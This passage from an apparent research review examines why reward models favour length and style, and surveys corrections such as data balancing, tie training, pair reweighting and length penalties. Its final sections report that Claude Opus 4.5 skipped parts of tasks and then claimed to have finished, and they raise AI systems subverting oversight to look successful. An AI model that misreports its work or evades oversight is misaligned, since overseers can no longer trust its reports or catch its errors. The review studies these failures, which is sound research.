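Hermann and colleagues set availability through the input in their artificial data. In a reward model, availability also depends on what the base model learned before training on any preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this earlier learning can leave lasting differences between reward models.

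Ten leading reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The base models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before instruction tuning.

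To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. The gap between them was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few thousand steps, and levelled off about a third of the way through training. With a larger dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap. A reward model built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many pairs.

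The layer that produces the score is new, so it can't carry a preference over from the base model. The difference must come from the internal states that the layer takes as input, which fits the idea that pretraining makes some cues easier to use than others. However, the two base models may both represent "love" and "freedom" clearly and differ only in which one they connect with "greatest". In that case, the reward models would inherit an association rather than a difference in how easy the cues are to use.

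One-word answers can't show whether reward models inherit a preference for length, but they do give a hint about formatting. When Christian and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models directly, the token that most distinguished Gemma was the marker for bold text, ahead of "Love". Such a tendency could explain the slight preference for bold text in Zhang and colleagues' baseline reward model.

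The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested allow a rough comparison of how the base model and the reward training affect the correlation between reward and length. Two of the Skywork models have about 8 billion parameters and went through the same training pipeline, but one started from Llama and the other from Qwen. Their correlations on RewardBench 2 were similar, at 0.27 and 0.30. The AllenAI model also started from Llama 3.1 8B but had different reward training, and its correlation was 0.37. In this small sample, the training recipe made more difference than the base model's family.

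Size made a larger difference than either. The Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.30 for the 8-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family. Length was almost perfectly readable in both, so the smaller model probably relies on it more because it reads quality less well. Reliance on length may depend on how easy length is to read compared with quality, and a better base model could change that without making length any harder to read.

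## Do reward models follow length because it is learned first?

A cue that a network can extract easily, such as length, tends to affect its scores early in training. According to the learning-speed explanation, learning length first weakens the signal for learning quality, because the pairs that length already explains contribute less to further training.

### How an early cue can weaken the signal for a later one

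A pair's weight in the gradient is one minus the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. Suppose the chosen response is more accurate in both of two pairs. In the first pair it is also longer, and the model has learned enough about length to give it a probability of 0.9. In the second pair the responses are equally long, and the model still gives the chosen one a probability of 0.5. The weights are then 0.1 and 0.5, so the first pair contributes only a fifth as much to learning about accuracy. Before the model learned about length, the two pairs had equal weight.

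*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in an analysis where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates it with a small network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. When a slight shift of the points made horizontal position enough to separate the classes, the network no longer used vertical position.

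In that example, the early cue fits every training point. Length fits only a modest majority of preference pairs, and the pairs it gets wrong gain weight as the model comes to rely on it. If the longer response wins a share q of pairs and the model gives it exactly that probability, the average weight is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

compared with 0.5 at the start of training. If the quality differences are similar in both groups of pairs, the signal for quality shrinks in the same proportion. The table applies this to the datasets of Singhal and colleagues and to two datasets that Curci and colleagues built by always marking the larger model's response as chosen.

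| Preference data | Longer response chosen | Average weight | Signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.49 | 1% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.48 | 4% |
| Synthetic dialogues | 63.1% | 0.47 | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B over Qwen3 0.6B | 81.7% | 0.30 | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B over Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 0.23 | 55% |

On WebGPT, learning length first can barely weaken the training signal for quality. Even a model that overconfidently gave every longer response a probability of 0.9 would have an average weight of 0.45. Length could weaken the signal much more in the last two datasets, and several cues together could weaken it more than length alone.

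Curci and colleagues used DPO to train policies on data from either a single pair of models or many models. The single-pair policies' implicit rewards ranked their training pairs more accurately, a difference of about 27%, but these policies did worse on benchmarks. Starvation would produce this pattern, and so would using style to recognise the larger model. Length wasn't the only such cue, because training on pairs from the OLMo 2 family also gave poor results, even though the chosen response was longer in fewer than half of those pairs.

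### A proof for a nearly perfect shortcut

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that a cue learned early can almost completely suppress one learned later. Their network has one hidden layer and classifies strings of bits. The label depends on whether the first two bits differ, a rule called XOR, and neither bit predicts the label by itself. A third bit, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining bits are noise.

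Early in training, the network's weights on the shortcut and on the XOR rule both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start. Once the network uses the shortcut to classify most examples confidently, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the XOR rule almost stops growing. The network ends up right on nearly every example where the shortcut matches the label and wrong on nearly every example where it doesn't. By then, it has seen enough data that it would have learned XOR if there had been no shortcut.

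The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the strings get longer. In simulations with larger values of λ, the network's weight on the shortcut rose and then fell. Several neurons learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive how long XOR takes to overtake the shortcut in a simplified network with one neuron. The XOR rule's growth rate contains the factor 2λ(1 − λ), the average weight from the table. If the weight on XOR starts at 0.01, the formula gives about 13 time units when 10% of examples contradict the shortcut, 59 when 1% do, and 404 when 0.1% do.

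In 37% to 44% of the pairs in Singhal and colleagues' datasets, the preferred response is the shorter one, so the proof's last phase doesn't apply to these datasets. The simulations match them more closely and suggest that a reward model would learn length first, learn quality later and keep both. But the XOR networks had error-free labels and no pretraining, and a reward model may never get such a clear signal about quality.

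### Which pairs early reward models learned

Singhal and colleagues studied how reward models learned individual training pairs. They trained each model for five epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded its confidence in every pair, meaning the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. They then averaged each pair's confidence over the last four epochs, leaving out the first to reduce noise.

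For most pairs, the average was close to zero, so the models still gave the annotator's choice a probability of about 0.5. The researchers then grouped the pairs by confidence and found that the share in which the longer response had won rose steadily with confidence. The longer response had won in most of the pairs that the models learned confidently. In the vast majority of confident mistakes, the model favoured the longer response over the shorter one the annotator had chosen. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

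Singhal and colleagues suggest that reward models may rely too much on a small set of easy, length-biased pairs and have trouble learning from the rest. Their results show that length explains most of the easy pairs. However, any model that relies heavily on length would produce the same pattern, regardless of the order in which it learned its cues. If length adds 2 points to the longer response's score, the model's confidence in the annotator's choice rises by 2 when the annotator chose that response and falls by 2 when the annotator chose the other.

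The pairs with near-zero confidence also don't seem to have lacked gradient. A pair with a confidence of zero still has a gradient weight of 0.5, as it did at the start, and a pair the model gets wrong by 2 points has a weight of 0.88. These pairs still contributed to training, but their contributions didn't add up to a rule the model could learn. Their labels may have been partly arbitrary, or the model may have been unable to detect the relevant differences in quality. On Stack Exchange and the dialogues, pairs whose confidence varied more between epochs tended to have positive confidence, which suggests that those models were learning something correct besides length.

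A pair can also have little influence because its two responses look alike to the network. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, showed that the size of the gradient at the scoring layer is

(1 − probability of the annotator's choice) × distance,

where the distance is between the network's final internal states for the two responses. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 in two pairs, with distances of 10 and 2. The updates have sizes 5 and 1. Even after the model has fitted the more distant pair to a probability of 0.9, its update still has size 1, as large as that of the closer pair, which the model hasn't learned at all.

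In RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and produced the weakest updates. The network often represents a correct solution and one with a single error in nearly the same way. Xie and colleagues rescaled the loss to give such pairs more influence, which raised accuracy on the reasoning category by more than 5% in some cases. So a reward model can be slow to learn to detect subtle errors from the start of training, even if no earlier cue has reduced the pair's weight.

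### Retraining on the low-confidence pairs

If easy pairs prevent a model from learning quality, removing them should help. Singhal and colleagues tried this by training new reward models on about half of each dataset, the examples they describe as low-confidence.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, low-confidence pairs | Correlation with length, all pairs | Correlation with length, low-confidence pairs |
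|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 58.8% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Stack Exchange | 70% | 59.5% | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Synthetic dialogues | 80% | 77.2% | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Accuracy fell on all three datasets. The correlation with length fell substantially only on Stack Exchange, where accuracy also fell the most. Policies trained on the new reward models did no better than the standard policies. Simulated annotators preferred them 44% of the time on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, and 50% of the time on the dialogues.

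These results are only weak evidence against the idea that easy pairs were the main obstacle. The new models were trained on half as much data, and the low-confidence pairs probably included more arbitrary labels. Pairs with small quality differences are also harder to learn from. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared DPO training on equal samples of 5,000 pairs and found that learning was slower and the resulting policies were worse when the pairs had small rating gaps than when they had large ones. It is also unclear which pairs Singhal and colleagues kept, because the condition printed in their paper requires a confidence below one threshold and above a higher one, which no pair can meet.

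### When do reward models learn length and quality?

To test directly whether reward models learn length first, researchers could save a model at short intervals during training, especially in the first epoch. At each checkpoint, they would measure its reliance on length with pairs of responses of equal quality but different length, and its accuracy with pairs of equal length in which one response contains a known error. Singhal and colleagues' results don't show this timeline because they left out the first epoch, and the reward models in their main experiments usually trained for only one or two epochs.

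The closest published measurement appears to be in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which concerns policies trained without a separate reward model. The researchers trained language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and calculated the share of variation in the implicit reward that length explained at different checkpoints. Length explained a larger share in the smallest model, and in policies held closer to their starting model. A policy that has moved only a little resembles one early in training, so the second result fits the idea that length is learned first.

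But the share explained by length can fall even if the weight on length stays the same, because other cues begin to matter. The study has no matching measure for quality. It also cites earlier work in which responses kept getting longer throughout DPO training, even after quality stopped improving. Length can therefore continue to gain influence late in training.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) recorded the training step at which models first distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one in each of 300 test pairs. The order in which models learned the pairs was very similar across 40 runs with different model sizes and training data. Comparing that order with the length difference in each pair would show whether models first learn the pairs in which the chosen response is longer.

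In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive reward models were to surface features during training, to correct the models rather than to chart what they learned. For each training pair, they used fixed rules to rewrite the chosen response with plainer formatting, wording or tone while keeping its content. They checked how much the rewrite changed the score gap between the two responses and whether it reversed their order. They gave less weight in the loss to pairs whose scores were more sensitive to the rewrite. The table shows how the timing of these measurements affected a 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench.

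| When sensitivity was measured | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (standard training) | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 88.7% | 72.1% | 38.5% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 90.0% | 73.2% | 40.2% |
| Throughout training | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |

Measurements before training are close to meaningless because the scoring layer has not yet learned anything, so the warm-up result is more informative. If reliance on surface features settled very early, one measurement after the warm-up should have identified the right pairs, but using it made the model worse. The affected pairs therefore seem to change as training continues. However, part of the benefit of repeated measurement may come simply from larger score gaps. These gaps usually grow during training, so the same rewrite changes scores more later on, and the method cuts the weights more.

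The improvement on Normal pairs is the best sign that surface cues had made it harder for the model to learn quality. Both responses in these pairs have the same style, so weakening a style preference shouldn't by itself change which one scores higher. The model apparently became better at detecting errors. But accuracy on these pairs rose by only 1.4 points in a model with 8 billion parameters, and the method may also have reduced the influence of badly labelled pairs.

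### Separating speed from availability and predictivity

Cues that are more available or more predictive are also faster to learn. In the linear model of Moya and colleagues, the first training step changes each cue's weight in proportion to the cue's average difference between chosen and rejected responses. Amplifying the cue makes this difference larger, and it also makes each unit of weight change the score more. The cue's early effect on the score is therefore proportional to

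amplification² × m,

where m measures predictivity as before. With the earlier values of m for length on WebGPT and a quality cue that is right 70% of the time, length would have the larger early effect if it were amplified more than about 1.9 times as much as quality.

If the cue that a model learns first also ends up with the most influence, learning it first may not be the cause. The same availability or predictivity that led the model to learn it early could have given it the most influence in any order. To test whether order matters, experimenters have to change the order in which the model learns the cues while keeping the cues the same.

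In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to compute two features from 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared when they also counted every other pattern among the four inputs as part of the hard feature.

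Learning order therefore explained part of the difference, but Lampinen and colleagues measured how strongly the network represented each feature, not how much the network relied on it. Each feature also had its own output, so the features didn't compete to explain the same label. In a comparable test for reward models, one model would train first on pairs of equal length and then on pairs in which length predicts the label, and another would train on the same pairs in the opposite order. Both models would then need to finish on the same mixture of pairs, since otherwise any difference in their reliance on length might only reflect what each had seen last.

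## What do reward models use when length is balanced, penalised or removed?

Attempts to stop reward models from following length also test how the models choose cues. All five explanations predict that a model will rely on length less once it stops predicting the labels, but they differ on what happens next. A model that used length only because it helped prediction should lose about as much accuracy as length had contributed. Under the learning-speed explanation, removing an early cue should strengthen the signal for quality, so the model should get better at judging responses of equal length. Under the availability explanation, a model that can't easily extract quality should fall towards chance or rely on the next cue it can extract. A preference for short descriptions or low sensitivity would also favour another surface cue, provided that cue still predicts the labels.

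### Balancing the training data

Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by length difference, in steps of ten tokens. In groups where longer responses won more often, they discarded some of the pairs won by the longer response until longer and shorter responses won equally often. In a separate experiment, they kept the original data and added mismatched pairs, in which a rejected response to the prompt was labelled better than a chosen response to a different prompt.

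| Dataset | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, mismatched pairs added | Correlation with length, original data | Correlation, balanced | Correlation, mismatched pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 62.5% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.35 |
| Stack Exchange | 70% | 61.9% | 72.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Synthetic dialogues | 80% | 73.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

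On WebGPT, balancing the training data by length removed the reward model's preference for longer responses, but its accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than chance. If longer responses still won more often in the test pairs, some of that fall is expected, because the model could no longer gain accuracy by favouring them. Balancing also discards at least 11% of the training data, which may have lowered accuracy further. Still, with accuracy this low, the model is unlikely to have become much better at judging quality. The result is consistent with the model having been able to learn little besides length from this data, and it provides no evidence that relying on length had kept the model from learning to judge quality.

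In the Stack Exchange data, the reward model could use cues other than length. When trained on length-balanced data, it still got 61.9% of pairs right. A policy trained against it wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 203 for the starting model. Simulated annotators preferred this policy to the standard policy 57% of the time.

The dialogue result is harder to explain, because the correlation between reward and length barely changed even though length no longer predicted the label. The reward model may not be using length at all. Many of the rejected responses in this dataset were deliberately unhelpful, so a reward model that learned to recognise a helpful manner could score longer responses higher because they show more of it.

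The mismatched pairs cut the correlation by a third to a half without lowering accuracy. In these pairs, relevance to the prompt predicts the label, while length tends to predict the wrong one because chosen responses are longer on average. This is the best sign in these experiments that the original models relied on length more than they needed to.

### How balancing can teach a penalty for length

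Balancing the data by length can teach a reward model to prefer shorter responses, even when the annotator has no such preference. Suppose again that an annotator judges only quality, with k = 0.5, and that length and quality have a correlation of 0.3. On the original data, an ideal learner gives quality a weight of 0.5 and length a weight of 0. In pairs where one response is longer by one standard deviation, the longer response is better by 0.3 on average, so its log-odds of winning are about 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. Balancing discards some of its wins until the log-odds for the group are zero, which subtracts 0.15 from the log-odds in every pair in the group, including pairs of equal quality. On the balanced data, the ideal learner therefore gives length a weight of about −0.15 and scores the shorter of two equally good responses higher.

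Forcing the correlation between score and length to zero has the same effect. If quality has a weight of 0.5 in the score and a correlation of 0.3 with length, the weight on length must be −0.15 to cancel the correlation. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) adds a training penalty on the squared correlation between scores and each of several features, such as length, tone and sycophancy. Penalising several features together makes it harder for the model to replace one with another, but a strong enough penalty would also produce a negative weight on any feature that is positively correlated with quality.

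Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, looked for drawbacks of such corrections on WebGPT. They argue that some questions call for long answers and others don't, and they divided the pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral groups by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. They also built an adaptive reward model with separate outputs for quality and length, plus a third output, computed from the prompt, that sets how much length counts.

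| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Average tokens from the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

The error rates probably overstate the harm from balancing. If the longer response won in most of the length-sensitive pairs, any model that favours length will do well on them, whether or not the question needed a long answer. A model that ignored length and was right 60% of the time would have an error rate of about 40% in both groups, which is close to the balanced model's results.

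The policies give better evidence. GPT-4o judged the policy from the balanced reward model better than the standard policy in 25% of comparisons and worse in 45%. It judged the adaptive policy better than the standard one in 37% and worse in 28%. The adaptive policy wrote less than the standard policy, so a bias toward longer answers in GPT-4o can't explain its advantage. Length apparently helps to predict preferences on some prompts and not on others, and a correction that treats all prompts alike discards that information.

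Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, took 50,000 pairs in which the longer response had won and rewrote responses instead of discarding pairs. GPT-4o-mini changed either a response's length while keeping its content, or its content while keeping its length. They attributed a reward model's ranking to length if more than half of the length-only rewrites reversed it, which happened in 47% of pairs. They then trained on the rewritten pairs, using the reversed ranking as the new label.

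Retraining raised the model's accuracy from 25% to 49% on Arena pairs in which voters had preferred a much shorter response, but lowered it from 72% to 49% on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs. The retrained model scored between 49% and 53% in all four RewardBench categories, so it had lost its preference for length without learning to identify better responses there. This may be partly because the labels came from a reward model's changed ranking instead of from people.

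A policy trained against this reward model nevertheless improved. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 37%, compared with 19% for a policy trained against the original reward model. Its responses were about half as long as those of the model it started from. Training against a reward model with no length preference would be unlikely to shorten responses that much, so this one probably favoured brevity in the policy's own responses, even though its results on fixed pairs didn't show this.

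### Training on equally good pairs

A tie is a pair of equally good responses with different surface features. Moya and colleagues add ties to the training data and label each one at random. This affects only the weight on the proxy cue, which is b in the earlier linear score, a · quality + b · length. The two responses in a tie have the same quality, so their score difference depends on b but not a. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.693 with either label. If they differ by 1, the loss is 0.313 with one label and 1.313 with the other, an average of 0.813. The model can lower this average only by moving b towards zero.

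The random labels matter because if the shorter response always won, ties would teach the model to penalise length. With random labels, ties stop having any effect once b reaches zero. For the annotator who judges only quality, the ideal weight on length is already zero, so ties don't change it, whereas balancing moves it to −0.15.

When score differences are small and the proxy features vary equally in all directions, the proxy weight shrinks to at most

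αv / (αv + (1 − α)t)

of its original size. Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, v is the variance of the proxy difference in those pairs, and t is its variance in ties. If a quarter of the data consists of ties and the variances are equal, the weight falls to at most 75% of its original size. If the proxy differences in ties have five times the variance, it falls to at most 37.5%. A few ties with large differences in length should therefore do more than many with small ones.

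In the hotel test described earlier, training with ties left accuracy at 92% when details such as lobby size went with the hotel's value. Accuracy rose from 74% to 83% when the details were uninformative and from 64% to 87% when they pointed the wrong way. The model could therefore judge a hotel's value from price, distance and rating much better than it did after standard training. The misleading details predicted the labels almost perfectly, so using price, distance and rating would have improved its predictions little until ties were added. This suggests that the model relied on the details because they were predictive, rather than because it simply couldn't use the better cues.

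A model that ignored the details entirely should score about the same in all three conditions if the pairs are equally hard. The tie-trained model scored 92%, 83% and 87%, which suggests that it still relied on the details to some extent, that the test sets differed in difficulty, or both.

For real preference data, random labels also override the preference of any annotator who favours the longer of two equally good responses. Using tie training therefore means deciding what the reward model should value, as well as correcting what it learned.

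A tie is useful only if the model scores its two responses differently. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues rank ties by the size of this difference, m, without needing to know the proxy features. Under a simplified model of how ties vary, a tie's expected effect is proportional to m · tanh(m/2). A tie with a score difference of 2 should then reduce reliance on the proxy features about 12 times as much as one with a difference of 0.5.

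The researchers tested selection on misleading pairs, using 500 ties. In the hotel task, selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random. In a second task, the safer of two responses was always correct, but it usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Selection raised accuracy on this task from 59.3% to 68.4%. The ties were easy to construct because the researchers could swap a hotel's irrelevant details or delete emojis without changing what made the response better. Making an ordinary answer longer without making it better or worse is much harder, and nobody has shown how to produce such ties reliably in bulk.

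### Reweighting preference pairs

Wang and colleagues changed how much each existing pair counts in training, using a quantity called its susceptibility. The method has four steps:

1. Train a reward model normally, then sample many slightly altered copies of its weights that still fit the training data fairly well.
2. Record each copy's loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench.
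3. Check which losses move together. If copies that fit a particular pair better also do better on Hard, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. A pair's susceptibility is this predicted effect, calculated from the covariance between the two losses.
4. Choose the desired changes in the benchmark losses, solve for the pair weights that should produce them, and retrain.

The main target raised the Easy loss and lowered the Normal and Hard losses. The weights averaged 0.97 across 74,508 pairs. About 5% were negative, and the researchers swapped the labels for those pairs. On a 9-billion-parameter reward model, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%. Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points and Normal accuracy by 1.5.

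Style therefore lost much of its influence, but the model did not learn quality any better. The learning-speed explanation predicts a rise in Normal accuracy, and the target even included a lower Normal loss, so this result supports that explanation less than the DynaCF experiment did. Some of the Hard gain may also be specific to RM-Bench, because the researchers used it both to set the weights and to measure the result.

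The results also varied by subject: Hard accuracy rose by 36.0 points on chat and 13.7 on mathematics, but by only 0.3 on code. Before reweighting, the model got 73% of Normal chat pairs right, 61% of mathematics pairs and 52% of code pairs. Style therefore lost the most influence on chat, where the model was already most accurate, and almost none on code, where its accuracy was close to chance. A second target set separate goals for each subject and put the most emphasis on code, but Hard accuracy on code still rose by only 2.1 points. These results are consistent with a model relying on style when it can't measure quality well. The training data may also contain too few code pairs in which style and correctness conflict.

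Reducing the influence of length also made the model worse on harmless questions that sound alarming, where Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points. Wang and colleagues traced much of this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. In these pairs, the longer response was also the more appropriate one. The method had cut their average weight to 0.27, probably in large part because the chosen responses were so much longer. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the loss shrank to 13.3 points, and the overall gain on Hard remained. Weights based only on length did far worse, with Hard accuracy ending up above Easy accuracy and a larger loss on RewardBench 2.

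The researchers then reused the weights from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to train other models.

| Model trained with the weights | Change in Easy | Change in Normal | Change in Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 points | −1.3 | +16.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 |

The weights worked about equally well on the three Gemma models, despite a more than tenfold range in size, but had about a fifth of the effect on Llama. Before reweighting, the Llama model had nearly the same gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, 40 points compared with 45. The same data thus produced similar style reliance in both families, but apparently through different pairs. This suggests that the data largely set how much a model relies on style, while pretraining affects which pairs it learns this from. However, only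 one of the four models was from outside the Gemma family, and the researchers had tuned the strength of the weights on Gemma.

### Penalising length in policy training

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a length penalty from the reward when they train the policy. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that this often stopped the reward from rising. On the dialogues, where training worked, the average response fell from 94 to 72 tokens, but simulated annotators preferred the penalised policy's responses to the standard policy's 44% of the time.

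Lamparth and colleagues checked what else changes when a penalty succeeds in shortening responses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a newer Skywork reward model, using

reward = reward-model score − λ · (number of tokens / 100).

They ran the training four times at each penalty strength (0, 4 and 8). The table compares the runs with no penalty to those at strength 8.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
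|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The policy can get less reward from length, so optimisation moves it towards a correlated proxy, in this case confidence. They point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score low.

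Penalising length did not necessarily shift other proxies correlated with it. The penalised policies showed no clear change in sycophancy, although a length penalty might be expected to increase it. In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses to Reddit posts about personal conflicts, responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than others.

### Why a fixed test set can miss the shift

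Most tests of reward models use a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the policy to another proxy or makes its responses worse. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every response.

The proof relies on the fact that the trained policy depends on its starting model as well as the reward model. Under the usual objective, the best policy gives a response a probability proportional to

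starting probability × e^(score/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the fixed test the same and changes only the starting model. It constructs four starting models for which every test result is identical but the correction has different outcomes. In one, quality improves and no other proxy shifts. In another, quality improves but a proxy shifts too. In a third, a proxy shifts and quality doesn't improve, and in the last, quality falls without any such shift.

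A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed across the starting model's responses, each with a variance of 1. The reward model gives one point per unit of length, and β is 1. Removing the reward for length lowers the policy's average length by 1 and its average confidence by the covariance between the two. If shorter responses tend to be more confident, with a covariance of −0.5, average confidence therefore rises by 0.5. It stays the same if the covariance is zero and falls by 0.5 if the covariance is 0.5. A fixed test gives the same result in all three cases because it contains none of the starting model's own responses.

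In this example, confidence can rise even if the reward model gives it no weight. The rise in confidence in the Llama experiment therefore doesn't prove that the policy had started to exploit a second flaw in the reward model. Shorter responses may have been more confident, and they may have left out reasoning that helped with trivia questions. Accuracy fell whichever explanation is right, but repeating the experiment with a reward model that gives confidence no weight would help to separate them.

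Testers can detect such shifts by training one policy with the correction and one without it, then comparing the two policies' responses on quality and on other proxy cues. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough to distinguish the outcomes if testers can measure true quality and have listed the relevant proxies. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported all the necessary evidence. Twelve showed that a trained policy had improved but didn't report enough about other proxies to rule out a shift.

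*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects for length by estimating the average score at each length and subtracting it from a trained model's scores. This raised performance on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. When Lamparth and colleagues applied the method to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all AlpacaEval responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

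Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer models ended up favouring shorter responses. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length preference, whether that was for longer or shorter responses. On school arithmetic, all five models ended up favouring longer responses. A system that picks the best of several answers to a question relies on these within-prompt preferences. For one reward model, the accuracy of the arithmetic answers it picked fell by 3.6 points.

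## What does the length case suggest about other proxies in alignment training?

Some researchers see length bias as a small, visible example of a more general problem. Reward models trained on labels meant to track quality came to respond to length, and so did the policies trained with them. Similarly, training meant to give an AI system a goal could produce a system that pursues something merely correlated with it. The difference might show only in situations that training didn't cover.

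### From length to goals

Moya and colleagues base this argument on their theorem that preference training generally gives proxy cues some weight. They call the result policy misgeneralisation, in which the policy learns to optimise a correlate of quality instead of quality itself. Much of the earlier literature discussed such failures in hypothetical, highly capable agents. Moya and colleagues offer preference training as a case researchers can study now.

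In a post about the same work, Thornley and colleagues discuss apparent success, a more worrying proxy than length. During training, an AI system can usually look successful by doing what its developers want. With more ability and freedom, it may find other ways to look successful, such as subverting the oversight meant to catch its mistakes. Their model treats training as changing the weights on a fixed set of features. They call the model wrong but useful, and acknowledge that training could also change a language model's beliefs or how it represents features.

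Wang and colleagues, who reduced style bias by reweighting preference pairs, draw a different lesson from that bias, which they call a "litmus test" for alignment. They argue that developers who can't direct such trivial behaviour have little reason to expect to direct important behaviour. This argument works even if models learn the wrong length and the wrong goals for different reasons. But it depends on trivial behaviour being easier to direct, which isn't always true. On the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, reward models were much better at distinguishing refusals from harmful instructions than at ignoring style when the error was subtle.

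Passing the test would also prove little. Wang and colleagues relied on a benchmark whose builders knew which responses were wrong. The same method could work on any bias that a benchmark can measure. But for work that nobody can reliably check, there is no way to build a benchmark that separates good work from work that only looks good.

### Apparent success in current models

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this kind of behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The author often ran the models on long, difficult tasks with little supervision. Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts of large tasks and then reported that it had finished, often with a long list of what it had done. Opus 4.6 did this less. When the author asked Opus 4.5 whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once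 that it hadn't. Other AI models assigned to review the work sometimes accepted misleading accounts of it. Their ratings could be a poor guide to progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.

The post calls this apparent-success-seeking and blames it mainly on how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. The evidence is mostly one researcher's experience. The author says some examples may reflect a lack of ability, and closely supervised programming work would probably produce fewer of them. The author gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about the result.

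According to the post, most of the behaviour comes from a mixture of habits that did well in training, rather than from one coherent goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this weaker kind of motivation with the term "X-seeker", meaning a pattern in an AI system's computation that favours actions expected to lead to X. Training strengthens the pattern if the resulting behaviour is rewarded. Describing a model this way helps predict what it will do without implying that it has a long-term goal.

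A reward model only takes in text and returns a number, so it isn't an X-seeker even in this sense. The policy trained against it does act, but it can write longer responses simply because training reinforced them, without predicting what the extra length will achieve. To seek apparent success in an unfamiliar situation, it would have to work out what a grader will notice and choose its actions accordingly. Length bias therefore shows that a model can learn to favor a correlate of quality, but not that it will find new ways to pursue it.

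### When the proxy predicts the reward better than quality does

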